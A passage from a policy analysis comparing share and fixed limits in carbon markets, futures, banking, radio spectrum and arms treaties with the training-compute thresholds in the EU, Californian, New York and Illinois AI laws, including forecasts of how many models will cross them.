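Companies can hold some allowances beyond the limit to cover their own emissions. This exemption is a sufficiency rule, since it depends on how much the holder needs. It makes sense for carbon because officials can check a factory's emissions and speculators have no emissions to cover. The same exemption would defeat a compute cap, since an AI developer can use nearly every chip it gets.

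In the carbon market for power plants in the north-eastern United States, one bidder may buy at most 25% of the allowances in each auction. There is no limit on holdings, so a company could buy 25% at every auction and then buy more from other owners. The market's independent monitor has repeatedly reported no evidence of anticompetitive behaviour. This is only weak evidence that the 25% limit works, because the market has many bidders and might be competitive without it.

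Futures exchanges limit how many contracts a person may hold for speculation. These position limits are mainly meant to prevent a corner, in which a trader buys so many contracts that sellers can't find enough of the commodity to deliver and have to pay whatever the trader asks. Federal limits covered nine agricultural contracts when the CFTC, the US futures regulator, proposed new rules in 2020. The rules it adopted cover 25 commodities, including oil and natural gas. In the last weeks before delivery, when a corner is easiest, the limit is a fixed number of contracts, which the CFTC sets at no more than 25% of the estimated deliverable supply. Companies that use futures to hedge business risks can get exemptions.

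Traders therefore face a fixed limit, but the regulator sets it relative to supply and has to update the number as supply changes. A compute cap could work the same way. The law could set a maximum share of the world's compute, and a regulator could announce each year how many H100-equivalents that share allowed. Companies could then plan purchases without guessing what their rivals would buy, although the number could be badly out of date by the end of the year if the world's compute tripled in that time.

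The regulator would still need a reliable estimate of the total. The CFTC is asking the public how to estimate the deliverable supply of compute and what share the largest suppliers have, which suggests it doesn't yet have good figures for either.

### Counting affiliated companies

Any of these limits would be useless if a company could avoid it by splitting its holdings among subsidiaries. The rules differ mainly in how much of another company someone must own before that company's holdings count as theirs.

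| Right | Main limit | How the rules count affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic fishing quota | 12% of all quota by value | Under the 2006 Act, companies count as one if one owns most of the other or controls it in another way |
| Pacific groundfish quota | 2.7% controlled, 3.2% used by one boat | A part-owner's share of a company's quota counts, as does quota the person controls by other means |
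| Californian carbon allowances | Formula based on the year's supply | Companies with a majority-ownership link share one limit |
| North-eastern US carbon allowances | 25% of each auction | Affiliated bidders share one limit |
| US commodity futures | Fixed number of contracts, at most 25% of deliverable supply near delivery | All positions of a company count if the trader owns 10% or more of it, unless the two trade independently |

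The choice of rule matters a lot for AI companies. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Microsoft owns about 27% of the company. If a compute law used the majority rule, none of OpenAI's compute would count towards Microsoft's limit unless a regulator found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI in some other way. Under a rule that counted compute in proportion to ownership, about 470,000 H100-equivalents would count. Under the 10% rule from futures, all 1.74 million would count.

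The majority rule is the easiest to avoid, since a company could own 49% of every leading developer and stay within a strict cap. The 10% rule is much harder to avoid, but it can count the same chips several times when a developer has several large shareholders. It could also discourage the investments that let independent developers buy compute. Counting in proportion to ownership avoids double counting, but it treats a passive investor with a 27% stake the same as an investor with an equal stake who can choose the board.

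None of these percentages measures power that comes from a contract. A landlord that owns no shares in a laboratory may still be able to shut it down by ending its lease. The Pacific groundfish rules partly address this by counting toward a person's limit the quota they control through contracts or loan conditions, with an exception for banks that take quota as security. A compute law could copy the rule, but the exception would need careful drafting, because some of the companies that finance AI developers also sell them chips and compete with them.

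## Fixed and relative limits in banking, radio spectrum and arms control

Governments have used both fixed and relative limits on banks, mobile phone companies and their own armed forces, often for long enough to see how well the limits held up. It is usually hard to say what the limits achieved, because other laws and circumstances changed at the same time. The best comparison comes from banking, where US regulators score the same eight companies by both a fixed and a relative method.

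### A fixed line for large banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted stricter rules for banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied them to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold more capital (funding, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses) and plan for their own orderly failure. The threshold triggered these requirements but did not limit how large a bank could grow.

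In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank regulation to $250 billion. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* provides for these standards to prevent or mitigate risks to financial stability, and allows the Federal Reserve to apply them to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, the change automatically released five US banks from the stricter standards and left another 11 to the Fed's discretion.

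Economic growth explains little of the increase. US output rose by less than 40% in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold that had grown with the economy would have been about $70 billion. Regional banks had complained for years that the old threshold was too low, and Congress came to agree.

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets shortly before it failed in March 2023. Regulators guaranteed all its deposits because they feared the panic would spread, which suggests that a bank well below the new threshold could still threaten the banking system. The Fed's review blamed the bank's managers, but also found that the lighter rules after 2018 had made supervision less effective. Stricter rules might not have saved the bank, since its depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

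Fixed thresholds can also become too strict if nobody updates them. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that some of the Fed's dollar thresholds haven't changed in four decades, which burdens small banks as prices rise. The Fed is working on a rule to adjust them every five years. That schedule would be far too slow for compute thresholds. If the world's total compute tripled every year, as it roughly did in 2025, it would grow 243-fold between adjustments.

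### A score based on each bank's share

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, uses a relative measure to decide which banks matter most to the world economy. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method. It has five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, connections to other financial companies, complexity, and how hard the bank would be to replace. Each category contains one or more measures, and on each of them:

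score = 10,000 × the bank's amount / the total for all banks in the sample

The sample includes the world's 75 largest banks, and a bank's overall score is the average of its five category scores. A bank with a 3% share in every category scores 300. A bank that scores at least 130, an average share of 1.3%, counts as systemically important and must hold extra capital. The rules don't cap a bank's size, but the extra capital requirement increases with its score. It starts at 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets and at first rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points, so a bank that scores 300 must hold an extra 1.5%.

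Regulators use shares because a failing bank does more damage if others can't quickly take over its business. A similar worry is that customers of a dominant compute company would have nowhere else to go.

*Global systemically important banks* (2013) explains that the Basel Committee first planned to freeze the totals for three years, to give banks an absolute target. The committee dropped this plan because exchange-rate changes would have distorted the scores, and because scores could have jumped whenever it updated the totals.

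The United States added a fixed version in 2015. Its largest banks calculate two scores, one of which is the international score, and face whichever surcharge is larger. The other score uses a measure of short-term borrowing instead of the category for hard-to-replace services, and multiplies most of a bank's dollar amounts by fixed numbers based on world totals from 2012 and 2013. The Fed wanted a bank's score to depend only on its own activities, so that banks could plan more easily.

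The two scores then diverged. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) compares them for the eight US banks on the list. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the banks' combined score rose by 18% under the fixed method and fell by 3% under the relative one, because they had grown a lot during the pandemic, but so had banks elsewhere. The Fed calls systemic risk "inherently a relative concept" and proposes to divide most of the fixed multipliers by 1.2, which would almost exactly close the gap (1.18 / 0.97 is about 1.22). It would then lower the multipliers each year in line with US economic growth.

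This last step changes what the banks are compared with. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, a commentary in the trade publication Risk.net, calculates that adjusting for economic growth since 2015 would have cut the multipliers by 39.4% by 2025. Dividing them by 1.2 cuts them by only 17%. A compute law would also have to choose what to compare a company with, since the company's compute could be growing faster than the economy but more slowly than its rivals' compute.

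The banks have pushed hard for a revision. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest US banks, argues in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that fixed totals made surcharges rise with economic growth instead of risk. Opponents told the Fed that the requirements should go up because the failure of one of these banks would now do more damage. Walker (2026) reports in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that the gap between US and international surcharges has become the widest on record. At the start of December 2026, the Fed expected to finish the new rule soon.

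Under the proposal, the Fed would also freeze the multipliers if average economic growth over three years were negative, because raising them in a recession would make banks hold more capital just when they were weak. A share cap on compute could have a similar freeze, so that a company wouldn't have to scrap chips because its rivals had gone bankrupt. But the freeze would also let the surviving company stay dominant, which a share cap is mainly meant to prevent.

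### How banks responded

Libertucci, Araujo and colleagues (2024) point out in *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* that the international score, like a share cap, lets all banks grow together. Between 2013 and 2022, the average score of systemically important banks fell by 5%, while that of the other banks rose by 2.6%. The systemically important banks had grown, but the others had grown faster. If the totals and exchange rates had stayed at their 2013 values, the average score of the systemically important banks would have fallen at first and then risen above its starting level. Their average score also fell when Libertucci and colleagues measured it against the growth of the world economy.

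To find out whether the surcharge caused any of this, the study compared systemically important banks with others before and after the rules began, across 126 banks in 22 countries. It found no evidence that the surcharge slowed banks' growth, but the surcharge may have changed what they did. Relative to their size, systemically important banks cut back on complex derivatives and hard-to-value assets and increased their cross-border lending. Cross-border lending also counts towards the score, so the banks didn't escape it entirely. But because the score averages several measures, a bank can offset growth in one by shrinking another. An AI company under a similar score could rent out more chips and offset the increase by reducing its training runs.

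The surcharge might make banking more concentrated. Libertucci and colleagues cite earlier research that found that the less profitable of these banks shrank to lower their scores, while the more profitable ones did not. If that continued, the strongest banks would face weaker competitors.

The date of the count matters too. US banks currently report several of the measures as of the last day of the year, so a bank can lower its surcharge by briefly cutting those activities in December. The Fed wants to use averages over the year instead. If a compute law counted chips on one day, a company could let its rental contracts end the day before and renew them the day after.

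A relative score also needs good information about everyone, because when one bank corrects its figures, every other bank's score changes. The Basel Committee uses a fixed threshold to identify banks that might belong in the sample. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish their figures. The Committee may raise this threshold to €350 billion, which would cut the number of banks reporting from outside the main sample by 60%, according to Walker (2026) in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*. A share cap on compute would probably need a similar reporting threshold, and raising it could let a fast-growing company go unreported.

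### The 10% caps on deposits and liabilities

The United States also caps banks' shares of deposits and liabilities. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 let banks expand across state lines but barred them from buying a bank in another state if the combined bank would hold more than 10% of the nation's deposits. It also set a 30% cap within each state, which states could change. Dodd-Frank added a cap on liabilities, which are everything a company owes. A financial company generally can't take over another if the combined company would have more than 10% of all financial companies' liabilities, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations. Those liabilities total about $23.8 trillion for the year from July 2026, according to PRIA's *New Cap Bars Banks From Topping $2.38 Trillion* (2026), so the cap is about $2.38 trillion.

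Both caps limit takeovers but not growth by other means. A bank with 9% of deposits can't buy one with 2%, but it can win the same customers with better interest rates. A similar rule for compute wouldn't cover most growth, since AI companies mainly grow by buying and renting chips.

Katie Cox, a former Fed official, says in *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023) that nobody did empirical work to justify the 10% deposit cap. No bank was close to 5% in 1994, so Congress thought 10% was generous. Roger Ferguson, then a Fed governor, said in the American Banker's *Anti-Bigness Sentiment Keeps Deposit-Share Caps Alive* that caps focus more on perceptions of concentrated power than on economics. He meant this as a criticism, but the worry about concentrated compute is also partly about power that economists don't measure.

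Concentration rose a lot under the deposit cap. Corbae and D'Erasmo (2020), in *Rising Bank Concentration*, calculate that the four largest commercial banks' share of insured deposits rose from 15% in 1984 to 44% in 2018. The 2018 figure averages 11% per bank, though shares under the law are measured against a somewhat broader total.

The cap may still have slowed concentration. The same law opened the whole country to the largest banks, so they would probably have grown even faster without the cap. But it couldn't have stopped any mergers until a bank came close to 10% of deposits, and it has exceptions. *Market Share Caps*, from ILSR, an advocacy group that opposes concentrated corporate power, criticizes the exception that lets a bank exceed the cap by buying a failing institution. JPMorgan Chase, which already had more than 10% of deposits, used this exception to buy First Republic Bank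 in 2023. The exception protects depositors in a crisis, but that is also when the strongest company can most easily buy its rivals, and the same would be true in an AI bust.

The state caps were easier to remove. More than 15 states dropped theirs within ten years, often after lobbying by banks, according to ILSR. National share may also be a poor measure of the choices customers have. *Nationwide Branching and its Impact on Market Structure, Quality and Bank Performance* (Dick, 2003) found that regional concentration rose dramatically between 1993 and 1999, while two or three banks still controlled over half the deposits in the typical city.

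### Radio spectrum

Mobile phone companies need radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries calls and data. In 1994 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses spectrum in the United States, limited each company to 45 megahertz (MHz) in each area. The FCC was about to auction new licences and didn't want the established carriers to buy them all. About 180 MHz was available for mobile service at the time, so the fixed limit also capped each company's share at 25% and left room for at least four companies.

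The FCC raised the cap to 55 MHz in rural areas in 1999 and everywhere else in 2001, after carriers argued that they needed more spectrum for new services. Three companies could then hold 165 of the 180 MHz between them. The FCC abolished the cap at the start of 2003 and began to judge each deal separately.

The FCC replaced its fixed cap of 55 MHz with a screen, which it used from 2004 to decide which deals needed a closer look. The screen is set at about one third of the spectrum suitable for mobile service in an area. It rose from 70 MHz at first to 95 MHz in 2007 because the FCC had made more spectrum available. The old cap would have become much stricter relative to the total, perhaps so strict that new spectrum went unused. But the change also turned a hard limit into a trigger for review, since a carrier may exceed a third if the FCC approves.

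The country had six national carriers when the cap ended. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004, Sprint and Nextel merged in 2005, and T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, which left three. Regulators had hoped that Dish, a satellite television company, would become the fourth, but in 2025 its parent company agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX.

Three is also the smallest number of companies that could all stay within a one-third share. But the screen alone does not explain the mergers. Building a national network is very expensive, and smaller carriers might have struggled under any rule. The old cap would have forced Cingular to give up spectrum in many cities, but it might not have prevented the merger. Officials' willingness to oppose mergers probably mattered more than the percentage. When AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile in 2011, the screen was still at about a third, but the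 government opposed the deal and AT&T abandoned it.

Carriers can partly make up for a lack of spectrum by building more antennas. If each antenna serves half the area, the same frequencies can carry about twice as much traffic. Spectrum also varies in quality, because low frequencies travel farther and pass through walls more easily. A carrier could stay under the screen while holding most of this low-frequency spectrum, so in 2014 the FCC began reviewing holdings below 1 gigahertz separately. A compute regulator would have similar trouble with chips that have equal peak speeds but different amounts of memory.

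Shares of spectrum are much easier to calculate than shares of compute because, as with fishing quotas, the government controls the total and knows who holds each part.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 five countries agreed to stop competing to build battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers), Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The negotiators agreed on a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the first three but wrote it as fixed tonnages, so a navy knew its limit without having to count anyone else's ships.

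Japan had wanted 70% of the American total and got 60%. That difference can matter a lot in a contest that favours the larger side. Under the earlier contest formula with *m* = 2, a navy with 70% of its rival's strength has 33% of the influence, and one with 60% has 26%. As part of the bargain, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for their larger fleets to fight near Japan.

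The treaty stopped most battleship building for over a decade, and the largest navies scrapped many ships. But the five countries that signed it could still build any number of cruisers, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. All five were soon building cruisers close to these limits. A treaty signed in London in 1930 limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy refused to accept those limits.

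Aircraft carriers were a different kind of substitute because the 1922 treaty capped them too, at 135,000 tons for the United States and 81,000 for Japan. It also let both countries turn unfinished capital ships into carriers. It was not yet clear that carriers would become more important than battleships. A limit on compute could likewise preserve the proportions between leading companies' compute even after compute stopped mattering, for example if better training methods made chips less important.

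Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio, and Japan eventually demanded equality. When the other powers refused, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which ended two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was far over the old limit of 35,000 tons per ship.

An equal fixed limit would have avoided insulting Japan, though Britain and the United States probably wouldn't have accepted it. A compute treaty that allowed China three-fifths as much as the United States would have the same problem as the naval treaty. The country with the smaller amount has a strong reason to leave once it thinks it can catch up, and once it leaves, the others won't want to obey the limit alone. In the 1930s, the others would at least have had warning, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. A country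 can add chips much faster, and it can rent them abroad.

### The sufficiency rule for conventional forces

At the end of the Cold War, NATO and the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led alliance) negotiated limits on the weapons a country would need for a surprise attack in Europe. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, gave the two alliances equal totals. It also had a "sufficiency rule" for individual countries:

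| Weapon | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one country | One country's share of both alliances' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 33% |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 34% |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 38% |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 38% |

The negotiators set the sufficiency rule's limits by bargaining over shares, although the name suggests that they worked out how many tanks a country needs to defend itself. NATO first proposed that no country should have more than 30% of the permitted total, and the final figures were somewhat higher. The rule therefore worked as a comparative cap, and its main target was the Soviet Union. But its numbers were fixed once the treaty was signed, so the Soviet Union could have kept 13,300 tanks even if every other country had scrapped its own.

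The treaty's members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons within a few years, and inspectors visited bases to check. Some of these cuts might have happened without the treaty, since the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and many of its members could no longer afford large armies.

The Soviet Union also found ways around the limits. The treaty applied only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and before signing it, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals. Moscow then claimed that several army units belonged to the navy and didn't count. Western governments delayed ratification until Moscow agreed in 1991 to make up for the reassigned units with further cuts and to destroy some of the equipment it had moved.

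Later that year the Soviet Union broke up. Its successors divided its allowance, and Russia got 6,400 tanks, 16% of the combined total, so the sufficiency rule no longer restrained anyone. The alliance totals also made less sense after 1999, when Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO but still counted towards the eastern total.

Members revised the limits as these problems appeared. In 1996 they loosened the limits on Russian forces near the Caucasus, where Russia had fought a war in Chechnya and said it needed more weapons. A 1999 agreement would have replaced the alliance totals with limits for each country, but it never took effect because NATO members wouldn't ratify it until Russia withdrew troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped observing the treaty in 2007 and left in 2023, and NATO members then suspended it.

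Compute would be even easier than tanks to move outside the area a limit covers. A tank beyond the Urals has to travel thousands of kilometres by rail before it can fight in Europe, but a company can use chips in an exempt country over the internet on the day they are switched on.

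## Compute thresholds in AI law

The AI laws passed so far avoid most of these problems because they don't limit how much compute anyone may have. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all set thresholds in FLOP, and all of these trigger duties such as testing a model, publishing documents or reporting accidents.

### The thresholds in force

The EU has the lowest threshold. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the AI Act as of July 2026. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer, whatever its revenue, must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold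 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 29 August, its AI Office used its investigatory powers for the first time, asking some leading developers for information about safety and security (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

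The American thresholds are ten times higher. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

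Illinois adopted California's two thresholds in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires an independent firm to audit large developers every year. New York's RAISE Act follows California closely too, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that their deadlines differ.

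| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue that brings extra duties | Time to report a serious incident | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None, all duties apply at any revenue | Without undue delay | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California | 10^26 operations | $500 million | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York | 10^26 operations | $500 million | 72 hours | January 2027 |
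| Illinois | 10^26 operations | $500 million | 72 hours | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

A company that owned 80% of the world's compute and trained fifty models above 10^26 FLOP every year could comply with all four laws by completing the required tests and paperwork. If it rented out all its chips and trained nothing, the thresholds wouldn't apply to it.

Illinois comes closest to requiring a licence. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a model above the compute threshold in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. A developer that does both may train a model of any size. The European Commission's power to restrict a model is stronger, but it depends on what the model does and whether the developer complies, not on how much compute the developer has.

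One earlier rule did cover the computing capacity that companies held. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Companies had to report these clusters but didn't have to limit their size, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

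The Act requires the Commission to update the EU's compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The amendments of July 2026 gave companies more time to meet other parts of the Act but did not change the 10^25 threshold or the duties attached to it.

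### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the fullest defence of these thresholds. It argues that training compute is the best available first filter for finding models that may be dangerous. Researchers had found that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute increases, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, including of causing harm.

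Particular abilities are harder to predict. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law journal, reports that early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or multiply until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved abruptly. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. Either way, a regulator who knows only a model's training compute can't tell exactly what the model will be able to do.

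Compute has practical advantages too. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's methods. Compute is also expensive enough that a small company can't cross the threshold by accident. If an H100 costs $3 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million and one of 10^26 about $210 million.

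Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should require developers to notify the government and examine their models. The safeguards a model needs should then depend on the results of that examination rather than on compute. If a government does require precautions at the threshold, they say it should be able to drop any that turn out to be unnecessary.

Critics wanted governments to assess risks directly instead of using compute thresholds to decide which models to examine. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, raised this objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill with a compute threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* responded that every new model would then need expensive tests, which only the largest companies could afford. Testing a thousand small models to find one dangerous one seems a poor use of effort, although a cheap first test could rule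 out many of them. Newsom signed the present law in 2025, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Better algorithms

A fixed threshold can miss a growing number of dangerous models as training methods improve. The law journal article cites research finding that every nine months, better algorithms help language models as much as doubling the training compute would. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train at the end of 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP three years later, far below the EU's threshold.

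Heim and Koessler reply that the compute needed for a given capability falls gradually, so governments have time to adjust. Leading developers also use better methods to build more capable models, not just to build the old ones with less compute. A new dangerous ability should therefore still tend to appear first in the largest training runs, which the threshold covers.

This reply works well for the first dangerous model but much less well for later ones. Suppose the first model that can guide someone through making a weapon is trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so California's law covers it. Eighteen months later, if the research is right, another developer could train a model with the same ability using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law would not apply. The state would at least know what to look for by then, but it would have to lower the threshold or find another way to cover the second developer.

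Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold. If tests keep showing that models just above it are harmless, testing more of them is a waste. Cheaper chips also bring smaller developers above the threshold each year. A regulator may therefore want to lower the threshold out of concern about danger or raise it to protect small companies, and the EU's instruction to reflect the state of the art doesn't settle which to do.

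### Compute after the main training run

When the EU drafted its law, the main training run accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, argues that these figures are no longer a good guide. Developers now also train models to reason through problems step by step, which can improve them a lot with little compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 48% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, while o1, which probably builds on it, answered 77%. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as the original run, though OpenAI hasn't published the figure. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer.

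In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute of the main training run, because later training usually added about 1%. That advice is now outdated. Compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, according to the Epoch AI article, while compute for the main run grew four- or fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at 1% of the main run's compute and grows tenfold every four months, it exceeds a third of the main run's compute after eight months. The laws of California and Illinois sensibly count both the main run and later training.

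Compute thresholds work less well for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then distils it into a small one with 5 × 10^25. The small model is below California's threshold, although it learned much of what it can do from the large one. The developer is still subject to the law because it trained the large model. But if another company pays to use the large model and trains a small one on its answers, that company may have no obligations under the law. The EU counts the compute used to generate training data, which should help if the company knows how much was used.

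None of the four laws counts the compute a company uses to run its finished models. If two companies each trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, both would be below the American thresholds, even if one ran a thousand copies and the other ran a million. The second company could write far more software, answer far more customers or search far more computer systems for weaknesses.

Transformer suggests covering any model whose abilities match those of models above the threshold, and the Commission can do roughly this through its power to designate models. This approach helps with distillation and reasoning training. It helps less with the million copies, because no single copy is more capable than the original, though a regulator could count the number of copies as part of a model's impact. California has no comparable power. Its Department of Technology will review the definitions every year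 from 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Compute as a cost

The 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* contrasts compute thresholds with rules based on a bank's size. Banks generally want to grow, so a rule for large banks works against that aim. AI developers already want to use less compute for any given result because it is expensive, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

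Developers can save compute on one model, but they usually use the savings to train the next. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year even as methods have become more efficient. Transformer also questions whether a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about its training.

The extra incentive to stay below a threshold should matter mainly for developers close to it. A developer that planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP can avoid California's law by cutting the run by a tenth, while one that planned 10^27 would have to cut it by nine-tenths. If any company limits its training for this reason, it will probably be one trying to catch up. The effect is likely to be small in California, where a company with less than $500 million in revenue has few duties anyway, and larger in Europe.

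Hyperdimensional also argues that a compute threshold causes problems whether or not governments raise it. If they keep raising it, the law covers only the largest companies, even though smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, the law eventually covers much of the industry.

### How many models cross a fixed line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate how quickly the number of models above a fixed compute threshold would grow. Their forecast is based on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that, for example, cost more than $1 million to train or had over a million monthly users.

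They first project the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They then assume that 40% of the total goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% to training models for release in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the past, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and they assume this will continue, with some variation. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

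The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two forecast columns count all models released by the end of the year, and the last counts only that year's new models.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
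| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Each year, more models cross each fixed threshold than the year before. Some may fall outside the EU's law, for instance because their developers offer them only in China. But the database misses some models, and companies that substantially modify someone else's model could also have duties under the law.

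Kumar and Manning tested their method on past years. For 2023 it gives a median of four models above 10^25 FLOP, which matches the actual number, and all the true figures from 2020 to 2023 fall within the 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for their forecasts, but they used data from those same years to build the method, so it is weaker evidence than a successful test on other years would be.

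Comparing the forecasts with the counts in late 2026 would test them, but developers rarely publish their training compute. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At three a month, the total would reach about 90 by the end of 2026, somewhat above the median forecast of 77 but well within the forecast's interval, though two months is a short period to extrapolate from. The forecast of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP requires about one new model a month after April 2025. Bertuzzi's report that tens of models were about to cross the EU's 10^25 threshold fits the forecast of 77, but it would fit many other forecasts too.

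More models mean more work for regulators. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so there would be about two models per staff member if there were 77 models, and between four and five if there were 165. Developers do much of the work, and the unit needn't examine every model, but a fixed threshold could still leave the regulator with less time for the few models that matter most.

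### A line that moves with the largest run

A frontier-connected threshold depends on the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator identifies the model trained with the most compute at the start of each quarter. Developers have extra duties for any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute. With Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the record, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If somebody trained a model with ten times as much compute as Grok 4, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

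The forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year follows largely from the assumptions. Suppose the models released in a year use 10^27 FLOP of training compute in total, and the largest uses 20% of that, or 2 × 10^26. Suppose also that the models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the total, or 9 × 10^26. If they average 8 × 10^25 each, there are about 11 of them. If all these compute figures quadruple the next year, there are still about 11.

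The number of models near the top depends on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest run took half of all training compute instead of a fifth, the average would be about 2 × 10^26 and only four or five models would be near the top. Kumar and Manning assume that more developers will be able to train the largest models in future. If one company instead pulls far enough ahead, a frontier-connected threshold could cover only that company.

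For someone worried about concentration, the best feature of a relative threshold is that it puts extra duties only on the leaders. A new company that trains a model with a twentieth of the leader's compute has no extra duties, however large its model would have seemed a few years earlier, and the regulator can spend its time on the leaders.

However, the leader's record training run also sets the threshold, so by training one very large model it frees its rivals' models and its own smaller ones from scrutiny. It is unlikely to do this on purpose, since a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would cost about $10 billion at the rental price above, far more than the tests and reports. It seems more plausible that a leader would leave the record where it is and use its extra compute to run more copies of its models. Its followers would then catch up in training compute and acquire duties, while the leader's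 real advantage grew. A secret training run would have a similar effect, because the regulator would base the threshold on a record that was too low.

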